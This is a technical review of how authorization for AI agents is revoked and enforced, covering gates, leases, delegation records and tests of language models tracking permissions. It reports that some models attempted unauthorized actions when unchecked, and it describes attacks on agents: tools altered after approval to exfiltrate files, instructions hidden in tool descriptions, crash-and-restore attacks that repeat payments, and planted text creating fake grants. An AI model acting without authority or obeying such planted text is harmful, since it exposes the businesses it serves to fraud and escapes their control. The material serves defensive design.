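Khan measured the delay on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, using 20 conversations with SoundGate and 20 without. The agent made 20 writes through SoundGate, which released all of them and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. That delay would be unnoticeable in conversations that lasted about 37 seconds. The test was small, and every approval was given immediately, so it did not measure how long people take to approve writes.

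Stronger protection against failures adds delay. When SoundGate saved each decision to disk before replying, so that a crash could not erase it, the median delay was about 7 to 11 milliseconds. When Khan ran three copies with a simulated 10-millisecond round trip between them, the median rose to 21.5 milliseconds, and a single client could get only 26 actions a second approved. That rate is plenty for an agent that pays invoices but too slow for one that makes 100 calls a second, one after another.

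Checking only the actions that change something reduces the load. SoundGate doesn't check reads, because Khan designed it to hold back only irreversible actions in the outside world. AC4A also checks reads, which matters for confidential data because a later check can't undo the disclosure of a customer list that an agent has already copied. A company could send payments through the strict, slower gate and check routine reads against a recent copy of the permissions.

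When the gate is down, the safe response is to refuse. When Khan killed SoundGate mid-session, the connected tool refused to act. After a restart, SoundGate restored its saved decisions before accepting new work, and still recognized an old payment as a duplicate. Refusing protects the company's money but stops every agent at once, including those that are dangerous to interrupt. For the fraud monitor, the company could let the last answer stand for ten minutes if the gate doesn't respond, which amounts to a ten-minute lease.

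The most difficult case is an outside service that offers nowhere to put a gate, though the company can still control what it sends. Zhou and Zhang describe two ways to do this. In SUDP, a custodian holds the credentials, checks that the user approved the exact operation and carries it out, so the agent never has a key to use elsewhere. ceLLMate intercepts the requests that a browser agent sends to websites. Both can stop a request from leaving, but they can't control what the service does with the requests it receives, such as passing the work to another provider. They also don't help if the payment agent runs at the bank with credentials the bank issued.

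Friday's payment shows why the gate's location matters. If the payment agent sent the bank a scheduled instruction on Monday, the instruction passed the gate that day, when every grant was valid, and the bank will pay on Friday without checking with the company. The company could instead keep the schedule on its own systems and send the instruction on Friday, after a fresh check. If the payment has to be scheduled at the bank, the company needs the bank to ask for confirmation before paying, or at least to accept a cancellation and confirm that it took effect in time.

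## Which changes to a resource should withdraw access, and which should not

A gate can check whether the supplier folder still exists, but someone must decide beforehand when a missing folder should end the agent's access. An employee may have deleted, moved or renamed the folder, or the file server may be briefly down. Someone must make the same decision for cascades, surviving-path checks and leases, because none of them can determine which changes should end access.

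The table below is an analysis, not a standard. In the table, "suspend" means to block access but keep the grant on record, "narrow" means to keep only some of the permitted uses, and "remove" means to end the grant.

| Change | Likely signal | Harm if misread | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion | A "not found" error, or a notice from the owner | If taken for an outage, the old grant survives and may later match a new resource | Remove access to the resource; suspend actions that relied on it until a person decides |
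| Temporary outage | A timeout or a dropped connection | If taken for a deletion, a cascade removes access that someone must grant again | Suspend actions that need the resource; continue other work |
| Move or rename | A "not found" error at the old address | Legitimate work stops, or the agent follows the resource somewhere it shouldn't go | Continue if the identity and the access rules are unchanged; otherwise ask again |
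| New resource under the old name | Often none, because calls succeed | The agent trusts a stranger's data or sends the stranger its own | Remove the old grant; ask for approval of the new resource |
| Altered content | An update notice or a new version number | The agent acts on old or false data, or every small edit stops work | Reread and continue; suspend if a sensitive field changed |
| Changed tool | A notice that the tool list changed, or none if only the behaviour changed | The agent runs something nobody approved | Suspend the tool and ask for approval again |
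| Owner's departure | Often none | Nobody is responsible for the agent, or work that colleagues need stops | Narrow to existing work for a fixed period; remove if no new owner confirms |
| Restoration from backup | The resource or agent reappears | Revoked grants and spent budgets return | Restore data with only the grants that are still valid; require new grants for restored agents |

### Missing, moved or out of reach

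The error an agent receives often doesn't show why a resource is unavailable. On the web, code 410 means a resource is gone and probably won't return. Code 404 means only that the server didn't find the resource or isn't disclosing that it exists, so an agent can get this code when the resource has been deleted or moved, or when the agent's permission has been withdrawn.

MCP has a similar ambiguity. According to the changelog for its July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a missing resource returns the general error code for invalid parameters. The specification's *Tools* section (Model Context Protocol, 2026) uses the same code for a tool the server doesn't recognize. A deleted folder, a deleted tool and a mistyped argument can therefore produce errors that differ only in their message text. A server may also list only the tools that the caller's token permits, so a tool may disappear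 from the list because someone narrowed the agent's grant.

A company could avoid some mistakes by recording each resource as present, deleted or unknown. It would mark a folder as deleted only after the file server confirmed the deletion, and as unknown if the check timed out. A confirmed deletion can sometimes be reversed, as with Entra's 30-day recovery window, so the company could suspend the dependent grants during that window and remove them when it ends.

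Outages can also cause duplicate actions. Under the current MCP rules, a broken response stream loses the request in progress, and the client must send it again with a new request identifier. If the payment tool has already sent the money, the second request could pay the same invoice again. A payment key that stays the same across retries, like SoundGate's, would prevent this.

If the grant records the folder's address, a move looks like a deletion. If it records a permanent identifier, the agent can keep working after a move, which is usually right. But if an employee moves the folder into a restricted area for a fraud investigation, the agent should lose access even though the folder is the same one. The gate therefore has to check the new location's rules as well as the folder's identity.

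### Edited records and departing owners

The Model Context Protocol page on resources describes how a client can ask a server to notify it whenever a particular resource changes. The notice identifies the resource but not the edit, so the agent has to read the resource again to find out what changed. A change to a supplier's phone number shouldn't withdraw the agent's permission to pay that supplier, but a change to the bank account number should, because false account details are a common form of invoice fraud.

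Neither edit is a reason to stop the agent from reading the folder. But the approval of a particular payment may lapse, because the person who approved it saw a different account number. Zhou and Zhang give a similar example, in which a changed contact may invalidate a message already in a queue. The company would have to decide which fields each approval depends on.

An owner's departure doesn't change the resource but may leave nobody responsible for it. If the agent acted for one employee, its access should end when that employee's does, since the employee no longer has the authority to delegate. If it acted for the company, a successor can take over the agent. A 30-day lease would give the company time to find one, and meanwhile the agent could finish existing work but not delegate anything new. If the employee left because of misconduct, the company should suspend the agent immediately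 and check what it has been doing.

### A stranger's resource under an old name

Most of the changes above cause an error somewhere, but when a name gets a new owner, calls that had been failing may start to work again. Suppose a supplier publishes its account numbers on its website, and the company grants the invoice agent permission to read that address. The supplier closes and its domain registration expires. A stranger then registers the domain and publishes different account numbers at the same address. The grant still covers that address, so the agent reads the stranger's numbers as if they came from the supplier. If the agent also sends an access token with the request, the stranger may be able to use the token elsewhere.

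A resource's name can pass to a new owner. In work published in 2025, the security firm watchTowr registered about 150 abandoned names of storage buckets, which hold files on Amazon's cloud. Companies, governments and software projects had once used these names. In two months the buckets received more than eight million requests, including some for software updates. An attacker could have answered those requests with malicious files.

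In another case from 2025, Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security bought the domain of a failed startup and recreated its employees' email addresses. He could then sign in with Google to their old accounts on services such as Slack and Zoom, because those services recognized users by email address or domain, which he now controlled. Google also sends each service an account identifier that it never reuses. A recreated account has a new identifier, so a service that checked it would have treated Ayrey as a new user.

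A permanent identifier works the same way for a folder. Suppose the file system assigns the supplier folder the identifier 8f3a, and the company's grant refers to 8f3a instead of "Suppliers". After Wednesday's deletion, a colleague creates another folder called "Suppliers", which gets the identifier c271. The agent looks up the name and finds c271, but its grant covers only 8f3a, so the gate blocks the action. This works only if the file system never reuses 8f3a and the gate checks the identifier when the action takes effect.

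Many of the names agents use are less distinctive than a domain. Under the MCP rules, a tool's name should be unique on its own server, but two servers can each offer a tool called "search". A client that combines tools from several servers should add something to distinguish them, and shouldn't rely on the servers' names, which may also be the same. Handles, such as the identifier of a shopping basket, need similar caution under MCP because "a handle is a name, not a capability". A server that authenticates its callers should therefore check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle.

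MCP also requires clients to store their credentials under the identifier of the authorization server that issued them, and never to use them with a different server. This prevents an agent from sending one organization's credential to another by mistake. It offers less protection against someone who takes over the server's domain, because the identifier is a web address.

A permanent identifier is reliable only if a new owner of the domain can't copy it. A new owner can repeat any identifier the old website displayed and can get a valid security certificate for the domain. To detect the change of owner, the agent's system could save the supplier's public signing key at the time of approval and require later data to carry a matching signature. The new owner wouldn't have the private key needed to produce one.

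### Tools that change after approval

A tool can also change while its name, its address and its owner stay the same. MCP announces changes to the list of tools as follows:

1. The client fetches the list, which contains each tool's name, description and expected inputs, along with how long the client may treat the list as fresh. In the specification's example this is five minutes.
2. The client opens a notification stream and asks for notices about changes to the tool list. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the server must first confirm which kinds of notice it will send, and it must not send any kind the client didn't request.
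3. When the list changes, the server should send a notice. The notice doesn't identify the tool that changed.
4. The client fetches the list again and has to work out the difference itself.

A client can miss a change at several points. Sending notices is recommended but not required, and a client that never asked for them won't get any. The Python toolkit for the Model Context Protocol sends each notice only once, so a client whose connection dropped must subscribe again and fetch the list. The time limit on the list helps here, and the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced it describes it as a supplement to the notices. Some clients may also ignore notices they receive. A user complains of this in *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, though a forum complaint is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

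Even a client that receives every notice learns only about changes to the tool list. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) uses the term "rug pull" for an attack in which a provider changes a tool after the user has approved it. In the paper's example, a user approves a tool called Daily Wallpaper, which may access the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, the provider changes the code on its server so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them. The tool's name and version stay the same, so the client never asks the user to approve it again.

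They propose an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, or ETDI. The provider signs each tool's definition, which includes its description, its inputs and outputs, its version and the permissions it needs. Before offering the tool to the model, the client checks the signature with the provider's public key. When the user approves the tool, the client stores the version and a fingerprint of the definition. It then compares later definitions with that record:

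- If the version is newer, the client asks for approval again.
- If the version is the same but the fingerprint differs, it logs possible tampering and asks again.
- If the version is older, the company's policy determines whether to allow the tool, warn the user or block it.

*Systematization of Knowledge (2025)*, a review of MCP security, describes a registry that would store public keys, signed definitions and a log of changes, so auditors could later check which version the agent had used.

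ETDI is good at detecting changes to a tool's definition. If a new version of the payment tool could also change suppliers' account numbers, the company would have to approve that version before the invoice agent used it. ETDI is less reliable when only the code changes. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a fingerprint of the formal description of the service behind the tool, so that a change to this description also requires a new version. But a dishonest provider could still upload the documents without changing the definition or the description, and every signature would remain valid. To stop this, the user's computer would have to prevent Daily Wallpaper from opening documents.

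If every change requires approval, correcting a spelling mistake triggers the same request as adding a new capability, and people who see many harmless requests may approve a dangerous one without reading it. Exempting changes of wording wouldn't be safe, because the model reads a tool's description when choosing which tool to use, and an attacker could hide instructions there. A company could instead show the reviewer exactly what changed. If the provider still offers the approved version, the agent could keep using it until someone has reviewed the new one.

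### Restoring old data and old agents

Suppose an administrator restores Monday's backup of the file system on Thursday to recover the supplier folder. If the backup includes permission records, restoring it may also bring back the finance agent's grant, which the company withdrew on Tuesday. If the employee deleted the folder because it contained false account numbers, restoring the backup also brings those numbers back.

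Restoring the old grants is quick and seems right after an accidental deletion. Requiring new grants is slower, but it prevents forgotten permissions from returning. For data, a company can get most of both benefits by keeping its log of revocations outside the backup. After restoring the folder, it would apply every revocation made since Monday before letting any agent use the folder. The finance agent's grant would stay withdrawn, and nobody would have to reapprove the others.

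Restoring an agent is riskier, because the agent may repeat something it has already done. *ACRFence (2026)* describes an attack in which an outside service crashes an agent just after an irreversible action. The software restores the agent to an earlier point, and the agent repeats the action with slightly different details, such as a new payment reference, so the receiving service may not recognize the duplicate. In tests with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, the action took effect twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. This small experiment shows that the restore caused the duplicates, but it does not measure how often real agents crash just after an irreversible action.

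The same paper describes an employee who restores an agent to the point just after someone approved an action, then directs it to use the approval for something else. To prevent this, the paper proposes that a credential the agent has used up must stay used up after any restore. *Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, warns that recovery can also restore a revoked permission. Only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed offered any way to roll an agent back, so there is little research on how to do so safely.

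*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes strict rules for agents that are replaced, copied or rolled back, including agents that rewrite their own software. Each installed version is a generation with its own number. If a company restores an old version, it counts as a new generation, even if the software is identical. It needs fresh authorization, based on evidence from someone outside the agent's control, and it can't use the old version's records.

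Budgets carry over too. A ledger outside the agents enforces the rule

spent by all generations + remaining budgets of active generations ≤ original grant.

Suppose the invoice agent has a grant of €5,000 and spends €3,000. The company replaces it with a new version, which can receive at most the remaining €2,000. The new version spends €500 and then starts to malfunction, so the company restores the old one. The restored agent can receive at most €1,500, although its saved records may show a higher figure. If the company makes two copies instead, it has to divide the €1,500 between them, as an agent would share a budget of calls with its helpers.

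The ledger stops the old generation and starts its successor in a single step, because a crash between separate steps could leave both able to pay. Each generation's record also lists all its ancestors. When the company revokes an ancestor, the ledger permanently rejects requests from every descendant, including any copy that was offline at the time. To continue after that, the company needs a new grant from an independent source, which the ledger accepts only when no generation in that group of agents is still active.

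Zhu and Wang tested 32 decisions in two versions of their system, and all 64 results matched the expected ones. The 32 decisions were also correct in a test with a modified tool from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own code. These tests show that the program follows its rules in cases its designers chose. The protection depends on every payment passing through the ledger. The prototype also doesn't check who is calling it, so a company would have to add that check before relying on it.

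Requiring new grants seems worth the trouble for agents that can spend money. Restoring a folder doesn't risk spending a budget twice, so the company can reinstate the folder's old grants after checking them against the revocation log.

### Stopping on doubt or keeping the service running

Often nobody knows yet which change has happened. One view is that an agent should lose access whenever the system can't confirm that it should have it. The opposing view is that most missing confirmations come from ordinary faults, so stopping the agent every time would do more harm than it prevents. An attacker could also stop a company's agents by blocking the confirmations.

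*Agent-ZTA* takes the cautious side by default. If a security record that an operation requires is missing, out of date or impossible to verify, the system refuses the operation. The paper admits that this can make services less available. But it also allows restrictions short of revocation, by calculating what an agent may currently do as

*E* = *D* ∩ *C* ∩ *K*.

*D* is the set of operations delegated to the agent, *C* is the set its branch of the workflow may perform in its current mode, and *K* is the set the policy permits given the latest security information. The agent may perform an operation only if it is in all three sets, so a change in security conditions can shrink the agent's access but never extend it beyond *D*.

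The mode can be normal, restricted or "jail". In the paper's example, a user delegates to agent A, which delegates to B, which delegates to C. When a monitor reports a problem with A, C can still read but not write, because the policy treats A's condition as relevant only to writing. If C takes in untrusted content, its branch can go into jail mode, where it might be allowed to read approved diagnostic material but not to write, publish or delegate. The problem can also affect B's work on that branch, but B's unrelated tasks continue.

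On Wednesday, restricted mode could stop the invoice agent from sending payments without affecting an agent that books travel. This would probably be better than stopping everything, but that depends on whether the company's policy links the right problems to the right operations. The policy could stop legitimate work if the links are too broad, or let a compromised agent keep its access if they are too narrow. *Agent-ZTA* illustrates its rules with worked cases but does not measure how often either would happen.

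A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *p* be the probability that an unexplained signal means the agent should lose access, *L* the loss if it wrongly continues, and *I* the cost if it wrongly stops. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*I*, or equivalently *p* > *I*/(*I* + *L*).

If a wrongful payment would cost €5,000 and a needless delay €50, the company should stop the payment agent when *p*, the probability that letting it continue would be wrong, is above about 1%. If needlessly interrupting a fraud monitor would cost €10,000 and wrongly letting it continue €500, the monitor should keep running unless *p* is above about 95%. These figures are invented, but they show how two people could agree on how reliable a signal is and still disagree about what to do. Uncertainty about the cause also favours suspension over removal, because a suspension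 is cheaper to reverse and so can be justified by weaker evidence.

Estimating *p* would require records of what each signal turned out to mean. For every "not found" error and timeout, an operator would need to log whether the resource came back, how long it was gone and whether it had the same identifier. If 99% of outages ended within ten minutes, a folder that had been missing for an hour would be much more suspicious. For changed tools, the operator would need to record how many changes were harmful and how many of the harmful ones reviewers caught. The operator would also need to record the harm caused by each interruption and by each action that should have been stopped.

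*Agent-ZTA* proposes a controlled comparison between its system and one that checks each request without considering the rest of the chain. Researchers would give both systems the same tools and permissions, vary the source and timing of security events, and record which operations continued on affected and unaffected branches. The results could show which system keeps a problem from spreading with less disruption. They couldn't be used to estimate *p*, because the researchers would choose how many of the events were real threats. That estimate has to come from the logs of companies running agents.

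## What must be recorded to know who loses access

Once a company decides that a change should end access, it has to find the access that depended on what changed. On Tuesday, whoever withdraws the finance agent's grant needs to know which agents relied on it and what else those agents could rely on. On Wednesday, the company needs to know which agents used the supplier folder and what they used it for. Someone has to record these links before the change, because the grant or folder that showed them may be gone afterwards.

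### Being entitled to act and being able to act well

An agent may need a resource to have permission to act, or only to do its work properly. The invoice agent needs a grant for permission to pay suppliers, and it needs the supplier folder to pay them correctly. Deleting the folder ends the agent's access to the supplier records but doesn't by itself end its permission to pay. The agent still shouldn't pay suppliers from memory.

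One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the agent could properly act if someone supplied what is missing by another route. If the accounts department emailed the current bank details, the invoice agent could properly use them to pay, so it needs the folder only for the task. But if the agent has lost its grant, having the correct information does not entitle it to pay.

If a company records task links and the links that carry authority as the same kind of link, a cascading revocation would withdraw payment authority whenever somebody removed a folder. If it records only the links that carry authority, nothing would stop Friday's payment from going out based on old notes. It seems better to record task links separately and let them suspend actions without changing the grant, so that payments can resume when the folder is restored.

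### Support sets

Zhu and Wang's paper on long-running agents gives an exact way to record the links that carry authority. For each piece of work, they record a family of support sets. Each set is enough by itself to support the work, every member of a set is necessary to it, and no set contains another. Their sets hold only authorizations, but extending them to include resources such as the payment tool lets the same record handle deleted resources as well as withdrawn authorizations.

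Write *F* for the finance agent's grant to the invoice agent, *P* for the procurement agent's grant, and *T* for the payment tool. If the company meant the grants as alternatives, the invoice agent's access to payments has two support sets:

{*F*, *T*} or {*P*, *T*}.

If the company required both grants, there is only one:

{*F*, *P*, *T*}.

Zhu and Wang warn against merging the sets into a flat list, because the list "*F*, *P*, *T*" doesn't show whether losing *F* should stop the agent. The rule that no set may contain another only removes redundant sets. When the grants are alternatives, {*F*, *P*, *T*} is also enough for access, but whenever it is intact, {*P*, *T*} is too, so access never depends on the larger set.

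The payment agent's access also needs the invoice agent's delegation to it, *D*. Reading the supplier records needs a reading grant, *R*, and the folder itself, *S*. With the two payment grants as alternatives, the record changes as follows:

| Access | Monday | After Tuesday's withdrawal | After Wednesday's deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent may pay | {*F*, *T*}, {*P*, *T*} | {*P*, *T*} | {*P*, *T*} |
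| Payment agent may pay | {*F*, *D*, *T*}, {*P*, *D*, *T*} | {*P*, *D*, *T*} | {*P*, *D*, *T*} |
| Invoice agent may read supplier records | {*R*, *S*} | {*R*, *S*} | none |

Only the reading access ends. When something changes, a program can update the record in five steps:

1. Identify the changed item by its permanent identifier.
2. Find every support set that contains the item.
3. Strike those sets.
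4. Remove an access only if it has no set left. If one remains, keep the access within that set's limits and move any work under way onto it.
5. Look up the item's task links and suspend the actions that relied on it.

For a temporary outage, the program would suspend the sets instead of striking them.

If two servers handle two withdrawals at once, they reach the right answer as long as both strike sets from the same record.

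The list of sets can become very long. If any five of ten managers can approve a payment, there are 252 support sets, so storing the rule "any five of these ten" is much easier. Chains of delegation have the same problem. Suppose twenty agents are arranged in ten levels of two, and each agent receives a grant from both agents in the level above. The company and the agents have made only 38 grants in total, but each agent at the bottom has 512 support sets, one for every route from the company.

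A practical record would therefore store the individual grants and, for each agent, a rule such as "either parent" or "both parents". After a change, a program starts from the company and marks an agent as authorized once enough of its parents are marked to satisfy its rule. It repeats this until it can mark no more. The program never marks two agents that support only each other, so it avoids the problem that loops caused in System R. VERA's search for a surviving path is the special case in which every agent's rule is "any parent".

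### Where the links can come from

An authorization server already records many of the grants it issues. It can also record delegations when an agent uses token exchange to request a narrower token for its helper. The token exchange standard includes a field called *act*, which names the agent acting now and can list the agents that acted before it.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, point out two gaps in that field. It names the agents but omits the limits that applied at each step, and the authorization server writes it alone, without proof that the delegating agent agreed. Their draft, which they submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in June 2026, would add a second field with one record per delegation. Each record includes:

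- who delegated, to whom and when;
- optionally, the permitted scope, a more detailed policy that software can enforce, and a description of the task in plain language;
- a reference to the person's original consent, where the system keeps such evidence;
- the authorization server's signature, and preferably the delegating agent's as well.

Both signatures cover the same contents, so a compromised authorization server could not forge an agent's signed delegation, and an agent could not later deny a delegation it had signed. Each delegation must be no broader than the one before it and must take place while the delegating agent's token is valid.

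In the invoice example, the payment agent's token would contain a record of each delegation between the company and the payment agent. If the server kept copies, it could find every token that passed through the finance agent's grant on Tuesday. However, the delegation-chain draft covers only a single line of delegations. It leaves cases where several paths meet at one agent, as they do at the invoice agent, to future extensions. A token that came through the finance agent would not record the procurement agent's grant, so the server could find what relied on the withdrawn grant but couldn't tell which of it was also supported by another grant.

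Under the draft, the authorization server may prompt a person to approve a delegation, for instance when the receiving agent is new or the operation is risky. That person could also record on the same screen whether the new grant is an alternative to the existing ones or an additional requirement, since this can't be recovered from the tokens later.

Logs of tool calls are the best source for task links because they show which files an agent read before it paid. But they may also include things the agent didn't need, such as a folder it opened once and ignored, and they omit unused backups. If the invoice agent always presented the token it got through the finance agent, a record built from its calls would contain *F* but not *P*, and the company would wrongly stop the agent on Tuesday.

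The links most likely to be missing involve things an agent leaves behind. Zhu and Wang list queue entries, scheduled jobs, webhooks, retries, reservations and credentials derived from other credentials, any of which can still lead to an action after the agent that created it has stopped. They also describe gaps that make these items impossible to trace, such as a remote agent that keeps no list of its helpers, a credential of unknown origin or a forgotten trigger, but they don't measure how often these gaps occur. They require each item to have a record of its support sets, the set it currently uses and what created it. If any of this is missing, the item counts as unknown, which is safer than assuming the withdrawal doesn't affect it.

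### Identical permissions with different futures

A list of current permissions, which many companies keep, is not enough to determine who should lose access. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why with an example. An organization lets Agent 1 export data, and Agent 1 passes the permission to Agent 2, which schedules an export. The organization then revokes its grant to Agent 1 and must decide whether the export should still go ahead.

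In one possible history, Agent 2's permission to export came only through Agent 1. In another, the organization had also granted it to Agent 2 directly. Before the revocation, both agents may export in either history. Even a full map of who can pass authority to whom, through any number of steps, is the same in both, because the organization could already pass authority to Agent 2 through Agent 1. After the revocation, a gate should block Agent 2's export in the first history and allow it in the second.

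Counting grants doesn't help either. In the version that Choi and colleagues gave to language models, the second agent holds two grants in both histories. In one history, its manager issued both, and in the other, the manager issued one and the organization issued the other. After 27 irrelevant events, the organization revokes the manager's grant, and the agent asks to post a message. The correct answer depends on who issued one grant near the beginning.

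Under Choi and colleagues' definition of a sufficient record, two histories may share a record only if every possible sequence of later grants, revocations and uses would be valid after both or after neither. Otherwise, some later sequence would be valid after one history but not the other, and a system with the same record for both would give the same answer in each case, so one answer would be wrong. Choi and colleagues present this argument as an application of a standard result from automata theory.

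The record has to cover every agent that might make a grant later, not just the path that gives an agent access today. Suppose the company has granted authority directly to an invoice agent and a procurement agent, and the invoice agent has no other source of access. A third agent may also have granted the procurement agent the same authority as a backup. If the company revokes both of its grants, the procurement agent can authorize the invoice agent again only if it has that backup. A record of only the invoice agent's current path would not show whether the backup exists.

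### How much information a list of permissions leaves out

Choi and colleagues also calculate how much a list can omit. Suppose the company grants a permission to agent A, A grants it to agent B, and B grants it to agent C. The company could also have granted it directly to B or to C, and A could have granted it to C. None of these three extra grants would change who can reach whom, because the chain already connects everyone, but each could matter later. Revoking any grants to C from the company and from B would show whether A had also granted C the permission, because C could then still act only if A had.

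With *N* agents in a chain, there are *N*(*N* + 1)/2 possible grants from someone earlier to someone later. The chain itself uses *N* of them, which leaves

*N*(*N* + 1)/2 − *N* = *N*(*N* − 1)/2

optional grants. Any combination of these can be present without changing the map, and the same test can detect each one. A record that handles every future correctly therefore needs at least *N*(*N* − 1)/2 bits beyond the map, for each kind of permission. For ten agents, that is 45 bits, enough to distinguish about 35 trillion histories that look the same today.

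45 bits is less than six bytes, and by this formula 1,000 agents would need only about 62 kilobytes, which a database can easily store. The result matters because a list of current permissions contains none of these bits, however carefully someone maintains it.

The extra information is necessary because permissions can be revoked. If they couldn't be, a record for ten agents would need about 10 bits, one per agent to show whether it has the permission. With revocation and no limit on who may grant to whom, the record needs about 100 bits, because each agent could hold a grant from the company or from any of the other nine agents.

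A company could save memory by allowing each agent only one parent, but it would lose backup paths. The record would then name at most one parent per agent, and by Choi and colleagues' formula ten agents would need about 32 bits. But if the company chooses the finance agent as the invoice agent's only parent, the procurement agent's grant can't keep the invoice agent working on Tuesday. Saving a few bytes isn't worth that loss, though a company can still have good reasons to allow only one parent, such as making it obvious who is responsible for an agent.

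The last theorem concerns records that keep only part of the information. Suppose *m* optional grants are each equally likely to be present or absent, a system retains at most *b* bits about them, and someone then asks about one of them at random. The probability of a wrong answer is at least *p*, where *p* is the number between 0 and ½ that satisfies

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) = 1 − *b*/*m*.

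If the system keeps none of the information needed to decide who loses access, its minimum error rate *p* is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. If it keeps half the information, it must be wrong at least 11% of the time. More reasoning can't reduce this minimum, because it doesn't restore the lost information. To do better, the system needs a new source, such as the original history or a ledger of grants.

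These results apply only when any one surviving path is enough for an agent to keep access. If an agent needs several grants together, the company must also record the rule that combines them.

### What language models did with the records

Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of invented histories like the two in the export example. Both histories in a pair had the same later revocation and the same question, but the correct answer was "allow" for one and "deny" for the other. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both correctly. A model that always answered "deny" would therefore get half the individual questions right but score zero on pairs. Guessing each answer at random would get a quarter of the pairs right on average.

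#### Summaries, full histories and trusted answers

One test used 16 pairs and four models with publicly available weights: Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Mistral Small 4. Each model received an extract of up to 256 tokens (word fragments) from the history. Three models got no pairs right and the fourth got two. When the models also received the correct decision from a trusted ledger, three got all 16 pairs right and the fourth got 15. When they received a fake decision in the same format, unrelated to the ledger, they got no pairs right, so the mere presence of an answer didn't help.

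This shows that the models could follow a correct answer once they had it, which is a useful but modest result. A fixed procedure produced the extracts, so the test also gives little evidence of how well a model would summarize a history itself.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had to work out its own answers. It got 30 of 32 pairs right with the full history and none with the extract. The two extracts in every pair were identical, which made a score of zero almost guaranteed, so the full-history result is more informative. In both of its errors with the full history, the model refused a request it should have allowed, so neither error would have let an unauthorized action through.

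The full history was not always enough. In a separate test, the four smaller models read the complete list of events but had to answer without writing out any analysis. Each got between 0 and 3 of 128 pairs right. When they received a more structured history and could analyse it first, three of them got at least 30 of 32 right on tasks with four separate permissions, and Mistral Small got 10. The tests differed in several other ways, so the chance to analyse first may not explain the whole gap.

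#### Memory that the model keeps itself

A long-running agent can't always reread everything, so in the test most relevant to a real deployment, models had to keep their own record. Qwen and Gemma received 64 events in eight batches. After each batch, the model rewrote its notes, and during the next batch it could see only those notes and the new events. The notes could be up to 1,024 tokens long, which was always enough because a complete and exact ledger never needed more than 833.

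The earlier events included direct revocations, cascades or expiries. The table shows how many of 32 pairs each model got right using its own notes, and how many it got right using an exact ledger instead.

| Earlier change | Qwen, own notes | Qwen, exact ledger | Gemma, own notes | Gemma, exact ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct revocation | 24 | 32 | 28 | 28 |
| Cascade | 19 | 30 | 18 | 31 |
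| Expiry | 14 | 32 | 15 | 29 |
| Total of 96 | 57 | 94 | 61 | 88 |

With the full history, Qwen got 90 pairs right and Gemma got 86. For direct revocations, Gemma's notes were as good as the ledger, but both models did much worse with their own notes after cascades and expiries. Part of the difference may come from the instructions. The models were told that the ledger was complete and authoritative and that their notes might be incomplete, which could have changed their answers even when the information was the same.

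Choi and colleagues also ran the saved notes through an ordinary program that applied the revocation rules exactly. This showed whether errors came from the notes or from the model's use of them, and both kinds occurred. In 19 of Qwen's 32 expiry pairs, the notes followed the required format but failed when the program applied later revocations. In all of Gemma's cascade pairs, at least one set of notes was invalid, typically because it kept a delegated grant but dropped the parent it depended on. Gemma's notes on expiries were adequate in 30 of 32 pairs, but the model answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

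More memory helped in a simpler test where the relevant grants didn't change. When the memory limit rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens, the number of pairs with usable notes rose from 0 to 32 out of 32 for three models, and from 0 to 17 for the fourth. This suggests that applying changes to the notes is harder than fitting the facts into them. An agent's permissions change in real use, so the simpler test probably overstates how well the models would do there.

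#### Advice and enforcement

In the last comparison, Qwen ran in an advisory setting, where every action it proposed went ahead. It attempted eight unauthorized actions in 128 histories, and all eight took effect. In a separate run of 128 histories, a gate checked each proposal against the trusted ledger. Qwen again attempted eight unauthorized actions, and the gate blocked them all.

The gate's perfect score was guaranteed by design, because it had an exact ledger and every action had to pass through it. The more useful finding is that the model's judgement was equally poor in both runs, and it answered no pairs correctly. A gate limits the damage when an agent wrongly decides to act, but it can't make the agent attempt a permitted action it has wrongly refused.

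The agent also should not decide when to consult the ledger. In one test with Qwen's reasoning mode on, the model could look up the correct decision but did so in only 24 of 64 cases. It was right in all 24, but got only 12 of the 32 pairs of cases right. In a later test with a different procedure, it looked up the decision in 58 of 64 cases and got 29 pairs right. Each of the three pairs it got wrong included a case where it hadn't looked. When the researchers supplied the decision every time, it got all 32 pairs right.

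### Whether a model's memory can be the record

On this evidence, a company shouldn't use a model's own memory as its record of who has access. Even when the notes had enough room for every relevant grant, the models lost at least about a third of the pairs. They made some of the errors even with adequate notes, so better note-taking alone would not have prevented all of them.

Choi and colleagues generated the histories from a few fixed patterns, and real permission records may be messier or may contain helpful clues that the researchers removed. Human reviewers agreed with the expected answers in the sample they checked, so wrong labels probably don't explain the results. The note-keeping tests covered only smaller models with public weights. GPT-5.6 did well with the full history, and it or a newer model might keep much better notes, but Choi and colleagues didn't test that.

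In these tests, the models received every event, in order, from a trusted source. Without that, even a better model could keep wrong records. In the invoice example, the company might withdraw the finance agent's grant on a server that the invoice agent never reads. The invoice agent's notes would then be out of date, even if it had correctly recorded every event it saw. An attacker might also use text that the agent reads to get it to record a grant that nobody made.

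The company could keep the grants and their rules in a ledger outside the agent, and have the gate check it before every payment. The agent can have a copy for planning, so that it doesn't waste time preparing payments it can't make, but the gate should rely on the ledger. Choi and colleagues point out that moving the record outside the model doesn't reduce what the record must contain. If nobody entered the procurement agent's grant, the gate would wrongly stop the invoice agent on Tuesday, however reliably it checked the ledger.

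## How an acting agent differs from a stored record

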